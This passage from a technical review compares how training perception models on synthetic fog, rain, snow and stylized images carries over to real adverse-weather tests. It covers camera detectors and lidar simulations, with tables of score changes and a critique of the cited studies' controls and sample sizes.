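| Stylized and ordinary | Faster R-CNN | +5.0 | – | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Rendered rain | YOLOv2 | +10.6 | – | +3.4 | – | – | +1.0 |
| Translated and rendered rain | YOLOv2 | +14.2 | – | +3.4 | – | – | −1.9 |
| Rendered rain | PSPNet | +2.0 | – | +6.9 | – | – | −1.8 |
| Edited by instruction | Faster R-CNN | +10.5 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +2.2 | +6.8 | +9.3 |
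| Edited by instruction | YOLOv10, medium | +9.1 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Edited by instruction | YOLOv10, nano | +7.9 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

The synthetic test for the stylized images is Cityscapes-C. For the three rendered rows, it is rain of 200 mm an hour in the first and 100 mm an hour in the other two. For the edited images, it is the average across CARLA's fog, rain and night. The studies use different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

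### Gains that disappear on real images

These training methods raised all eight scores on synthetic tests but only 12 of the 21 scores in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

The detector trained only on stylized images is the clearest case of gains failing to carry over. It scored 14.7 AP on Cityscapes-C against the ordinary detector's 12.2, but 18.7 against 23.6 in real snow. Training on both stylized and ordinary images gave the highest score on Cityscapes-C and in all three real conditions. Ranking the three methods by their Cityscapes-C scores therefore puts the best one first but the other two in the wrong order.

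Measuring performance relative to clear weather hides this failure. In snow, the detector trained only on stylized images kept 89.5 percent of its clear-weather score, while the ordinary detector kept 84.9 percent. But the stylized-only detector's clear-weather score was already a quarter lower, so it still scored lower in snow.

The severity of the synthetic test also affects which method looks better. Michaelis and colleagues tested their Cityscapes detectors on Foggy Cityscapes at three fog densities. In the thinnest fog, with a visibility of about 600 m, the detector trained only on stylized images scored 26.2 and the one trained only on ordinary images scored 30.2. In the thickest fog, with a visibility of about 150 m, the stylized-only detector scored higher, at 22.5 against 18.7. The detector trained on both kinds of image scored highest at every density.

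The YOLOv10 detectors improved by 8 to 9 points on average in CARLA's simulated weather but showed no clear gain on ACDC, where most of their losses were about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Both detectors were also weak on clear real images, at 37.5 and 27.1 mAP50, and Gurbindo and colleagues suspect that the detectors need better training. Mahin and colleagues' smallest YOLO detector did much better on clear BDD100K images, though with different classes. A better-trained YOLOv10 might benefit more from the edited images.

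### How large the real gains are

Where both scores rose, the real gain was usually between a tenth and a third of the synthetic one, partly because the synthetic tests lower scores more and so leave more to regain. Ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 24.2 points lower on Cityscapes-C than on clean Cityscapes, but only 0.2 points lower on rainy BDD100K images than on clear ones. Michaelis and colleagues note that many images tagged as rainy show only a wet road.

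The share of the drop that training recovers is a fairer comparison. Combined training recovered 21 percent of the drop on the synthetic Cityscapes-C, 14 percent in real snow and 12 percent at night. By this measure, the real gains are a little over half the synthetic gain.

Training YOLOv2 on rendered rain helped much less in real rain than in rendered rain. In rendered rain of 200 mm an hour, its score fell from 34.6 to 20.4 without this training and to 31.0 with it, so training recovered 75 percent of the drop. In real rain, training raised the score from 16.3 to 19.7, which recovered 21 percent of the drop from the clear-weather score of 32.5. Some of the drop in real rain may come from differences in streets and traffic between the clear and rainy groups, which training on rain can't correct.

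The size of this gain is uncertain. Tremblay and colleagues tested on 609 rainy images from only 15 scenes, and they report the untuned detector's score in real rain as 16.3 in one part of the paper and 11.1 in another. These two baselines differ by more than the gain.

PSPNet is the only model in the table that improved more on real images than on synthetic ones, but its real test set had just 25 rainy images, which the team labelled itself. A few unusual scenes could account for much of the 6.9-point rise.

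Scores in clear weather help show whether a gain comes from preparation for bad weather or from better training in general. Combined training hardly changed the clear-weather score, so its small gains in snow and at night look specific to those conditions. YOLOv2, however, gained 1.0 point in clear weather after Tremblay and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 extra images with rendered rain. They did not train a control detector on the clear versions of those images, so the extra scenes may account for some of the 3.4-point gain in rain.

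The same check changes how to read the Faster R-CNN results in the instruction-editing study. The detector gained 9.3 points on clear images, more than in any bad weather, even though half of its clear training images had been replaced. The gap between clear and adverse conditions therefore widened, although Gurbindo and colleagues say that editing narrowed it. For fog, it grew from 20.6 to 27.9 points.

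An unusually poor training run on the unedited images could explain gains in every condition, including clear weather. The study resampled the test images to estimate uncertainty, but this doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. In CARLA, by contrast, training on the edited images lowered Faster R-CNN's clear-weather score by 4.3 points and raised its fog and night scores by about 15 points, so the benefit there appears specific to adverse conditions.

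### Simulated fog and snow for lidar

Lidar simulations change the measured points instead of the pixels of an image. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* describes how this works for each point in a clear scan:

1. The program weakens the echo from the object by exp(−2αR), where R is the object's distance and α is the fog's attenuation coefficient. At 30 m, with a visibility of 50 m, less than 3 percent of the echo remains.
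2. It calculates the strongest echo that the fog itself would send back along the same beam.
3. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point closer to the sensor, where the lidar would have registered the fog. Otherwise the point stays in place with a weaker intensity.

The study trained five detectors on clear scans from Seeing Through Fog, with simulated fog of random density added to them, and tested the detectors on real fog from the same dataset.

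Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, did the same for snow with seven detectors. Their program scatters virtual flakes around the lidar, calculates how much of each beam they block, and moves a point to a flake if the flake's echo is stronger than the object's. It can also weaken echoes from the road, as a film of water would. They used the program to alter one training scan in ten.

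Both studies compared their simulations with earlier ones. The table gives average changes in AP for cars of moderate difficulty. Light and heavy snow are defined by the number of snow points near the car.

| Simulation used in training | Real test | Dense fog or heavy snow | Light fog or light snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 2021 model | Fog | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Fog, earlier model by Bijelic and colleagues | Fog | +1.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
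| Snow and wet road | Snow | +1.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Snow alone | Snow | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Snow, earlier model (LISA) | Snow | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fog, 2021 model | Snow | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Training on the new fog simulation raised car AP in dense fog for all five detectors. The gains ranged from 1.0 point for SECOND (43.0 to 44.0) to 4.6 points for Part-A² (38.2 to 42.8). In heavy snow, training on the snow simulation with a wet road improved all seven detectors, with the largest gain for PV-RCNN (39.7 to 41.8). Chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains, and Hahner and colleagues also averaged each snow result over three training runs. Clear-weather scores barely changed on average, so the gains seem to come from preparing the detectors for fog and snow.

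Training on synthetic weather recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost in real weather, especially in fog. The five detectors averaged 75.4 AP in clear weather and 41.5 in dense fog, and training on simulated fog recovered only 8 percent of that drop. In heavy snow, the drop was about 6 AP points, and training with simulated snow and a wet road recovered about a fifth of it. Much of the remaining loss is probably due to missing lidar points, which no training can restore. The snow results fit this explanation, since the average gain was 2.1 AP points for cars within 30 m but only 0.3 beyond 50 m, where cars have few lidar points to begin with.

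The fog results for pedestrians are less consistent. Three detectors improved by 1.7 to 5.1 points, and two got worse by 1.0 and 1.3. The dense-fog test included only 490 pedestrians, compared with 1,186 cars.

### Whether realism explains the difference

For lidar, the physical accuracy of the simulation seems to matter. LISA weakens every point according to its distance, while the newer snow simulation changes only the beams that flakes cross. Training with the newer simulation raised the average score in heavy snow, whereas training with LISA lowered it. The advantage of the more accurate model is smaller in fog, where the earlier model represents false echoes only roughly but still produced about two thirds of the newer model's gain.

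These comparisons may favour the newer simulations, because the people who developed them also ran the comparisons. Hahner and colleagues gave LISA the same snowfall rates and sensor constants as their own simulation, and those settings may not suit LISA best.

Camera images that look more realistic don't reliably train better models. Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people how realistic the rain looked in different images and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs scored 0.77, translated images 0.68, translated images with added streaks 0.52, and rendered rain alone 0.44. But training on translated images alone raised YOLOv2's score in real rain by only 1.8 points, about half the gain from training on either type of image with rendered streaks.

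The result is stranger because the real test images showed no visible falling rain. They had dark skies and blurred drops on the lens, which the streaks don't imitate. Training on partly hidden objects may have helped the detector recognize objects from less visual evidence, regardless of what hides them. However, rendered rain alone did not improve distance estimation from images, for which the translated images with streaks worked best. The most useful kind of synthetic rain therefore depends on the task as well as on how the rain looks.

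Stylized images give even stronger evidence that realism isn't the main explanation. They look nothing like weather, yet adding them to ordinary training images slightly improved detection in real snow and at night. By contrast, training on SFSU's physics-based fog did not help on ACDC.

The mix of training images can matter more than their realism. Michaelis and colleagues used the same stylized images in both of their experiments. Training on these alone lowered the score in real snow by 4.9 points, while combining them with the originals raised it by 0.6. The lidar simulations also left some training scans clear. ACDC's table lists only Foggy Cityscapes as SFSU's training data, so a lack of clear images might have contributed to its poor result, in addition to the unfamiliar camera and streets.

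No experiment here varies only the realism of synthetic fog in camera images. That would require training one network on Cityscapes with flat haze and another on Cityscapes with depth-aware fog, then testing both on ACDC's fog images. The haze and fog would need the same average strength, and both would need to be mixed with the same number of clear images.
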